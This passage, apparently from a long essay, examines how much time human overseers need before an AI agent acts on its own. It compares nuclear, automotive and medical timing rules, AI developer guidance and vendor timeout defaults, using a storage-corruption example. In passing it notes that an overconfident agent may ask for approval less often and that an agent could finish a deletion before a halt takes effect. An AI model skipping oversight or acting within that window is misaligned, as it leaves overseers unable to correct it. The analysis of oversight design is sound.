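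The reason for asking is also different. The storage agent consults the engineer because the engineer may know something that is not in the logs. The isolated Patriot crew knew little that the computer did not, and the Tupolev's captain knew less than TCAS about where the Boeing was going. Leaving the decision to them did not supply the missing information. Such accidents are a reason to send the question to someone who has the information, but they are weaker evidence about whether that person could use it in time.

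Finally, investigators study disasters far more closely than occasions when nothing went wrong. Nobody publishes a second-by-second account of a crew that doubted a symbol and held its fire, so these cases can show how a rushed decision goes wrong but not how often. Hindsight can also distort judgments about them. The Army's inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case because it found there had been enough evidence to call off the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the evidence was easy to recognise only for people who already knew what the missile was about to hit.

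## Written rules on minimum time, defaults and pauses

Aviation authorities stated plainly which of two conflicting orders a pilot should follow only after the collision at Überlingen. In some other fields, regulators have tried to decide before an accident what should happen if a person is too slow. Nuclear regulators rely on automation, the rules for automated cars rely on a safe stop, and the US rule on emergency medical research relies on permission granted in advance. Developers and governments now write rules for AI agents too, but few of those rules cover how long a person needs to respond.

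### Half an hour without the operators

When a nuclear power plant develops a serious fault, its operators may face dozens of alarms while they still know little about the cause. German practice is therefore to design plants so that operators need not act in the first 30 minutes. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes a similar rule, under which automatic systems must keep the plant safe on their own for about half an hour before the design may rely on operators.

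The half-hour starts when the control room receives the alert, although a version agreed by Western European regulators starts it at the fault itself. If the operators are likely to need more than 30 minutes to diagnose the fault and plan a response, the longer time counts:

earliest reliance on a person = time of the alert + the longer of 30 minutes and the time to diagnose and plan

The operators must then be able to finish acting while the safety system can still bring the plant to a safe state. By this standard, the storage company could not rely on its engineer in the first eight minutes, so the freeze would have to be automatic. If the freeze extended the deadline to an hour, the engineer could decide what to do next.

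Operators may act sooner, by starting a safety system early or repairing one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly to a continuing alarm. A storage system built this way would let the engineer order a freeze at any time but not lift it while mismatches were still spreading. That would protect the files from a hasty refusal, but it would also overrule an engineer who remembered the format change.

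The 30-minute figure is meant to make designers install automatic systems large enough to cope alone, because operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins. ONR states that the figure is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The 30 minutes do not restart when new information arrives, although the plant must still show that operators have time for each later task.

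ONR accepts less than 30 minutes for some simple actions. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls, few things can have gone wrong, and the right response is always to stop. The storage engineer, by contrast, is working on something else when the message arrives and has to choose between several responses.

### Timing the operators instead

*Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), a standard from the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, instead set minimum times that depended on how often engineers expected an event. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the figures in minutes.

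| Expected frequency at one reactor | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1, plus 1 per manipulation | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3, plus 1 per manipulation | 14 |
| Once in 100 to 1 million years | 20 | 5, plus 1 per manipulation | 26 |

These times came from measurements in control-room simulators, pooled across plants and set at a level meant to cover 95 per cent of responses. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean plant-design company, consider a flat 30 minutes too cautious. For a break in a pipe that carries water out of the reactor's cooling system, Korean safety analyses assume that nobody acts for 30 minutes. The analysis for the American plant on which the Korean plants are based assumes 10 minutes, which makes the calculated accident less severe.

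The evidence behind the table was weaker than it looks. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) tested an early draft on 24 groups of operators, who worked through ten simulated emergencies. Most responses came within the draft's limits. But operators were not systematically slower to respond to more severe events, although the draft allowed more time for them because of their severity. In the limited data on errors, operators also left out a required step more than 5 per cent of the time.

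In 1995, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) against relying on the 1994 standard because it could not review the standard's technical basis, according to the committee's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The NRC had been considering a time limit for operators since 1978. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, it closed the question without new requirements, on the grounds that better training and procedures had dealt with the problem. When the staff first ranked the issue, they assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands and that trained operators fail once in 100 under the stress of the first response.

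The NRC's most complete test of whether people can act fast enough covers fires, when some nuclear plants rely on staff to go to a particular room and operate valves or switches by hand. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (October 2007) defines the time available as the period from the first cue to the harm. The time required includes diagnosis, fetching equipment, travel, the action and a check that it worked. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. For example, one success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

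A reliable action needs spare time for things a drill leaves out, such as smoke, a locked door or fear. In 2004 six experts estimated how long a sequence that took 24 minutes in a hypothetical drill would take in a real fire. Their answers ranged from 28 to 46 minutes, and they agreed that the time available should be at least twice the time measured in a drill. The NRC wanted this figure for a rule it later abandoned, and the 2007 guide gives the factor of two only as an illustration.

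The results below apply the nuclear tests to the storage case, assuming that the engineer needs one minute to reply under the 30-minute rule and that a freeze moves the deadline to one hour.

| Test | Minutes needed | Enough time in 8 minutes? | Enough time in an hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute rule | 31 | No | Yes |
| 1994 standard, most frequent events | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 1994 standard, rarest events | 26 | No | Yes |
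| Twice the time for 300 words | 10 | No | Yes |
| Twice the time for 1,200 words | 22 | No | Yes |

The short explanation takes five minutes, so it is feasible, but it is not reliable by the experts' standard. Only the allowance for the most frequent events fits within eight minutes, and it applies to trained crews who follow written procedures.

Under the 2007 guide, staff responsible for these actions should also have no other duties during the fire, such as fighting it or working in the control room. An engineer who supervises six AI agents would not meet that condition. If a crew can't complete a drill in time, the plant must change the procedure or use another safeguard, such as fire barriers with automatic sprinklers. The current edition of the 1994 standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers methods for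 calculating, validating and tracking the time such actions require.

### Ten seconds, then a controlled stop

UN Regulation 157 sets conditions for cars that can keep to their lane without the driver's attention, originally at up to 60 kilometres an hour and now at up to 130. When the car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it must signal the driver to take over, and it must keep driving while it waits. The signal must become more insistent within four seconds.

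If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually in its lane, and is meant to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can take over at any point during the stop. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once, and if a collision is imminent it brakes or steers without first sending a request.

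The regulation also covers drivers who can no longer respond. The car must keep checking for signs that the driver is alert, such as eye movements or use of the controls. If it finds too few, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds it asks the driver to take over. An AI agent following a similar rule would check that its overseer was reachable before an emergency began.

Most drivers touch the controls in less than ten seconds, but they often need longer to understand the traffic around them. To keep the car safe, the regulation requires it to stop by default if the driver doesn't respond. This still carries some risk, since a stationary car in a motorway lane may be hit from behind.

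When the car can foresee an event, such as the end of a motorway, it must ask early enough to stop before reaching it if nobody answers. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about 160 more to stop at the maximum planned braking. It therefore has to ask at least 520 metres ahead, unless it slows down while it waits.

An agent's timeout should follow the same arithmetic:

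latest timeout = deadline − time the default takes to work

If the deadline is eight minutes and a freeze takes one minute to reach every storage machine, the agent has to stop waiting for an answer and start the freeze after seven minutes. If restoring the backup takes 20 minutes, it cannot be the default.

### Research on patients who cannot answer

Patients in the HERO-2 trial could agree or refuse, even if hurriedly, but people with severe head injuries or cardiac arrest often can't. A US rule from 1996, 21 CFR 50.24, allows researchers to enrol such patients in some trials without individual consent.

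An ethics review board must confirm that the trial meets strict conditions, and a doctor who has no other part in the trial must agree. The patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and taking part must offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit. Consent must be unfeasible for all three of these reasons: the patients' condition prevents them from giving it, treatment must begin before anyone could obtain it from a legal representative, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify future patients in advance. The trial must also be impracticable without the exception.

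Agent designers could copy the rule's condition about time. Researchers must use scientific evidence to define the treatment window, the period in which the treatment could still work. They must commit to looking for a legal representative during that window and, if feasible, asking for consent. If they can't find one, they must try to reach another family member and ask whether that person objects. They must also report their attempts to the review board.

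Before the trial, the researchers must consult the communities where it will take place and publish its plans, risks and expected benefits. An independent committee monitors the data, and afterwards the researchers publish the results. They must tell each patient or family about the trial as soon as they can, and the patient can leave at any time without penalty. Consultation is still weaker than consent, because a patient may never have heard of the trial or may have opposed it.

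Such permission can extend too far, as it did in a trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme. In the mid-2000s, US ambulance crews gave PolyHeme to bleeding patients under this rule, and hospitals could continue it for up to 12 hours after the injury. In a 2006 open letter, the bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson objected that the exception no longer applied once patients reached a hospital, because hospitals had a satisfactory treatment, donated blood.

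A pre-authorised freeze needs a similar limit. The engineer allowed the storage agent to freeze writes without asking because there might be no time to ask. Once the engineer starts reading the message, that reason no longer applies, and the agent should wait for an answer before it extends the freeze or does anything else.

### What developers tell their models about urgency

Rules for AI models have to cover far more situations than rules for reactors or cars, so developers tend to write principles instead of numbers. *Claude's Constitution* advises the model to be sceptical of others' appeals to urgency or special authority, and often to treat them as a reason to report a concern. This is sound advice against manipulation, since a false deadline is an easy way to make anyone skip a check, but it does not help when the deadline comes from the agent's own reading of the logs.

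Askell and Carlsmith also argue that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. Since waiting can waste a lot of time, they say the model should look for ways to ask someone, keep its choices clear and reversible, and continue useful work in the meantime. The storage agent could do all of this by freezing writes, asking about the backup and checking more folders while it waits, provided it had permission to freeze writes. The document relies on the model to judge how long to wait.

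OpenAI's updated Model Spec tells models to treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value, and to use judgment, within firm boundaries, when instructions don't cover a situation, such as an overseer not replying in an emergency. But two careful agents could disagree about whether the storage company values its files or its staff's ability to work more. A sentence the engineer had written a month earlier would settle the matter more reliably than either agent's judgment.

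### Power to stop without time to understand

A person can sometimes stop an AI system without understanding what it is doing. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The person giving the order needs only a suspicion, and the company can restart the job if the suspicion is wrong. A halt is therefore a good response when the overseer has too little time to read an explanation.

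The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order and cover only the time the machinery takes to carry it out. If a person takes two minutes to notice an alert and one to decide, the halt takes effect after three minutes and 35 seconds. An agent can also do a lot in the last 35 seconds, such as finish a deletion.

Stopping an agent does not stop the systems it manages, so the storage machines would keep copying damaged files with nobody watching them. The engineer would need a separate control for the storage system.

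### What governments and international experts require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on such systems too much, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state. These duties were delayed and now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

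The article does not specify how many minutes an overseer should have. One could argue that it sets a minimum indirectly, because nobody can interpret an eleven-minute explanation correctly in eight minutes. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the article wrongly assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time. It also points out that providers must design oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly require the organisations that use their systems to put those measures into practice. Those organisations mainly have to assign competent, trained people with the authority to act.

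Many agents, probably including an ordinary company's storage agent, are outside these rules because they are not high-risk systems. Article 14 is much more specific about one kind of high-risk system, those that identify people remotely from biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If either of them doesn't reply, no one may act on the match, even in an urgent case, though there are some exceptions for policing and border control.

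The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an international agreement among researchers, companies and government institutes on priorities for AI safety research. Its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles, two of which bear directly on urgent questions. Under interruptibility, people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls that the agent cannot tamper with. Developers should also provide graduated responses, from slowing the agent down to isolating it or shutting it off. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for stopping it and, where necessary, reversing its effects.

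Under the principle of human oversight, people should make decisions at defined points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Bengio and colleagues cite the Singapore government's framework, which recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any limits that users have set. None of these triggers depends on how much time the reviewer has. Bengio and colleagues also suggest relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. An agent can quickly build a record of reliability on routine work, but that record is little evidence of how it will act in an emergency.

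### Five minutes, then proceed

Companies that sell agent software have to set response times that governments have not specified. HiveMQ makes software that connects industrial machines, and its customers can use it to build agents. According to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a new agent acts without asking anyone unless the customer configures it otherwise. If an action needs a reply and none comes within five minutes, the agent by default proceeds as if a person had approved. Customers can change the wait and choose whether the agent then proceeds, skips the action for now or cancels it.

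The Electric Elves' designers also tried a five-minute timeout and had to replace it. In the storage example, the engineer needs exactly five minutes for the 300-word explanation, so a prompt and careful engineer would reply just as the agent went ahead.

HiveMQ suggests a short timeout after which the agent proceeds without approval, but only for actions where that is acceptable. For high-impact actions, such as stopping a production line or deleting records, it advises customers to require explicit approval and cancel the action if none arrives. For agents that run overnight, it suggests notifying someone on call or running them only during staffed hours.

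HiveMQ tells customers to match the timeout to the interval between the agent's runs, because if an agent runs every ten minutes and waits 15 for an answer, requests from several runs pile up. Matching them keeps the queue short, but the interval is unrelated to how long a person takes to read the question.

One example message in the documentation could delay the operator's reply. The agent asks, in the past tense, whether its change to an alarm threshold was appropriate, but it will not make the change until it gets a reply or five minutes pass without one. An operator who thinks the change has already happened has little reason to hurry. The wording seems to be a slip, but operators can't prioritize an urgent message that doesn't state what will happen and when.

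Amazon's cloud business, AWS, instead advises in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that an unanswered request should go to a second reviewer or to management, or end in a safe fallback, typically blocking the action. AWS warns against workflows without timeouts, which can leave an agent stalled indefinitely, and against showing reviewers a proposed action without the reasoning, data and possible consequences. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* requires explicit approval only for risky or irreversible actions. Medium-risk actions go ahead while the agent notifies an operator.

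AWS also lets a reviewer approve a type of action in advance. Each permission should cover a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and someone must be able to revoke it. Riskier actions should be ineligible for advance approval or need fresh confirmation at intervals. For example, a reviewer could give permission to freeze writes on one storage system for half an hour, but permission to "protect the files" would be too broad.

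### When to proceed and when to block

Whether proceeding or blocking is the better default depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is right, A the harm from taking it when it is wrong, and B the harm from not taking it when it is right. Proceeding has the lower expected loss if:

p > A / (A + B)

Suppose an unnecessary freeze costs $2,000 and failing to freeze during real corruption costs $100,000. The agent should then freeze without an answer if the chance of corruption is above about 2 per cent. If wrongly restoring the backup and wrongly leaving the system alone each cost $100,000, the threshold for restoring is 50 per cent, which an overconfident agent could easily cross by mistake.

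HiveMQ's default of proceeding is therefore defensible for small, reversible changes and for protective steps such as a freeze, but it is a poor default for customer emails, which HiveMQ itself treats as effectively irreversible. Blocking is defensible when the situation will be much the same in an hour, as with most payments or software releases.

Blocking an action because nobody has answered can be dangerous when the action is itself the safeguard. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent finds that a product has failed its quality checks and asks to stop the production line. The example uses the recommended setting, so the agent cancels the request if nobody answers within ten minutes, and the line keeps running. That may be right if stopping is expensive and the fault is minor. But if an unnecessary stop costs $10,000 and running with a real fault costs $50,000, stopping is better whenever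 the chance of a real fault is above one in six.

The two companies' general advice has the same weakness in the storage case. Both would treat restoring the backup as high-risk and block it if nobody replied, which is sensible. But a cautious designer might also classify a freeze as high-risk, because it stops the whole company from saving its work, and blocking the freeze would let the corruption spread. Designers therefore need to choose the default for each action by asking what happens to the system without that action.

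A default can also distort the record. HiveMQ suggests cancelling on timeout for actions that legally require a recorded human decision, because the log then contains a refusal even if the overseer doesn't answer. In that case no human made the decision, and an auditor who counted the entry as a human refusal would conclude that the overseer was working carefully when they may not have seen the question.

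### Who chose the number

The rules differ in who decides when time has run out, what happens if that decision is wrong, and whether the decision is based on measurements of how long people take to respond.

| Rule | Who sets the deadline | Can people undo the default? | Has anyone timed people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear 30-minute rule | Regulators set the half-hour, and engineers calculate when harm would begin | Usually, since a plant can restart after a shutdown | Not for the half-hour, but plants must estimate how long their own operators need |
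| US guidance on fires | Plant engineers, subject to NRC review | Depends on the safeguard that replaces the person | Yes, in drills at each plant |
| UN Regulation 157 | Regulators set the ten-second minimum, and the car decides when to ask | Yes, the driver can take over | Yes, in many simulator studies, with widely varying results |
| 21 CFR 50.24 | Researchers, using scientific evidence that a review board checks | Partly, since patients can leave but not undo a dose | The evidence concerns how long the treatment can wait |
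| EU Article 14 and the Singapore principles | Left open | Both call for ways to stop and reverse an agent | No time requirement |
| HiveMQ | The customer, or the software at five minutes | Depends on the action | The documentation cites no timings |
| AWS | The customer | A blocked action can go ahead later, but harm from the delay may remain | The advice cites no timings |

In the nuclear, driving and medical rules, someone other than the person or machine that wants to proceed sets or checks the deadline. An AI agent's customer may set the timeout, but the agent's own estimate often determines whether a question is urgent. HiveMQ's software can also use the agent's confidence to decide whether to ask, so an overconfident agent asks less often.

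Companies could time their overseers in drills, as the NRC expects plants to time their crews. They would run a drill for each type of urgent question and allow extra time for days when an overseer is slower. This would work for a freeze, because the engineer can rehearse it, but not for a question nobody has foreseen, because no drill could measure the response time in advance.

An advantage of a fixed minimum like the 30-minute rule is that it applies even to questions nobody foresaw. A company could decide that no agent may rely on a person's answer in less than, for example, half an hour, and that any system that could do serious harm sooner must have a safe automatic response. This would cause many unnecessary freezes, and some systems have no safe state in which to wait. Reactor designers could build the automatic systems before the plant opened, whereas companies often add agents to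 systems that nobody designed to pause.
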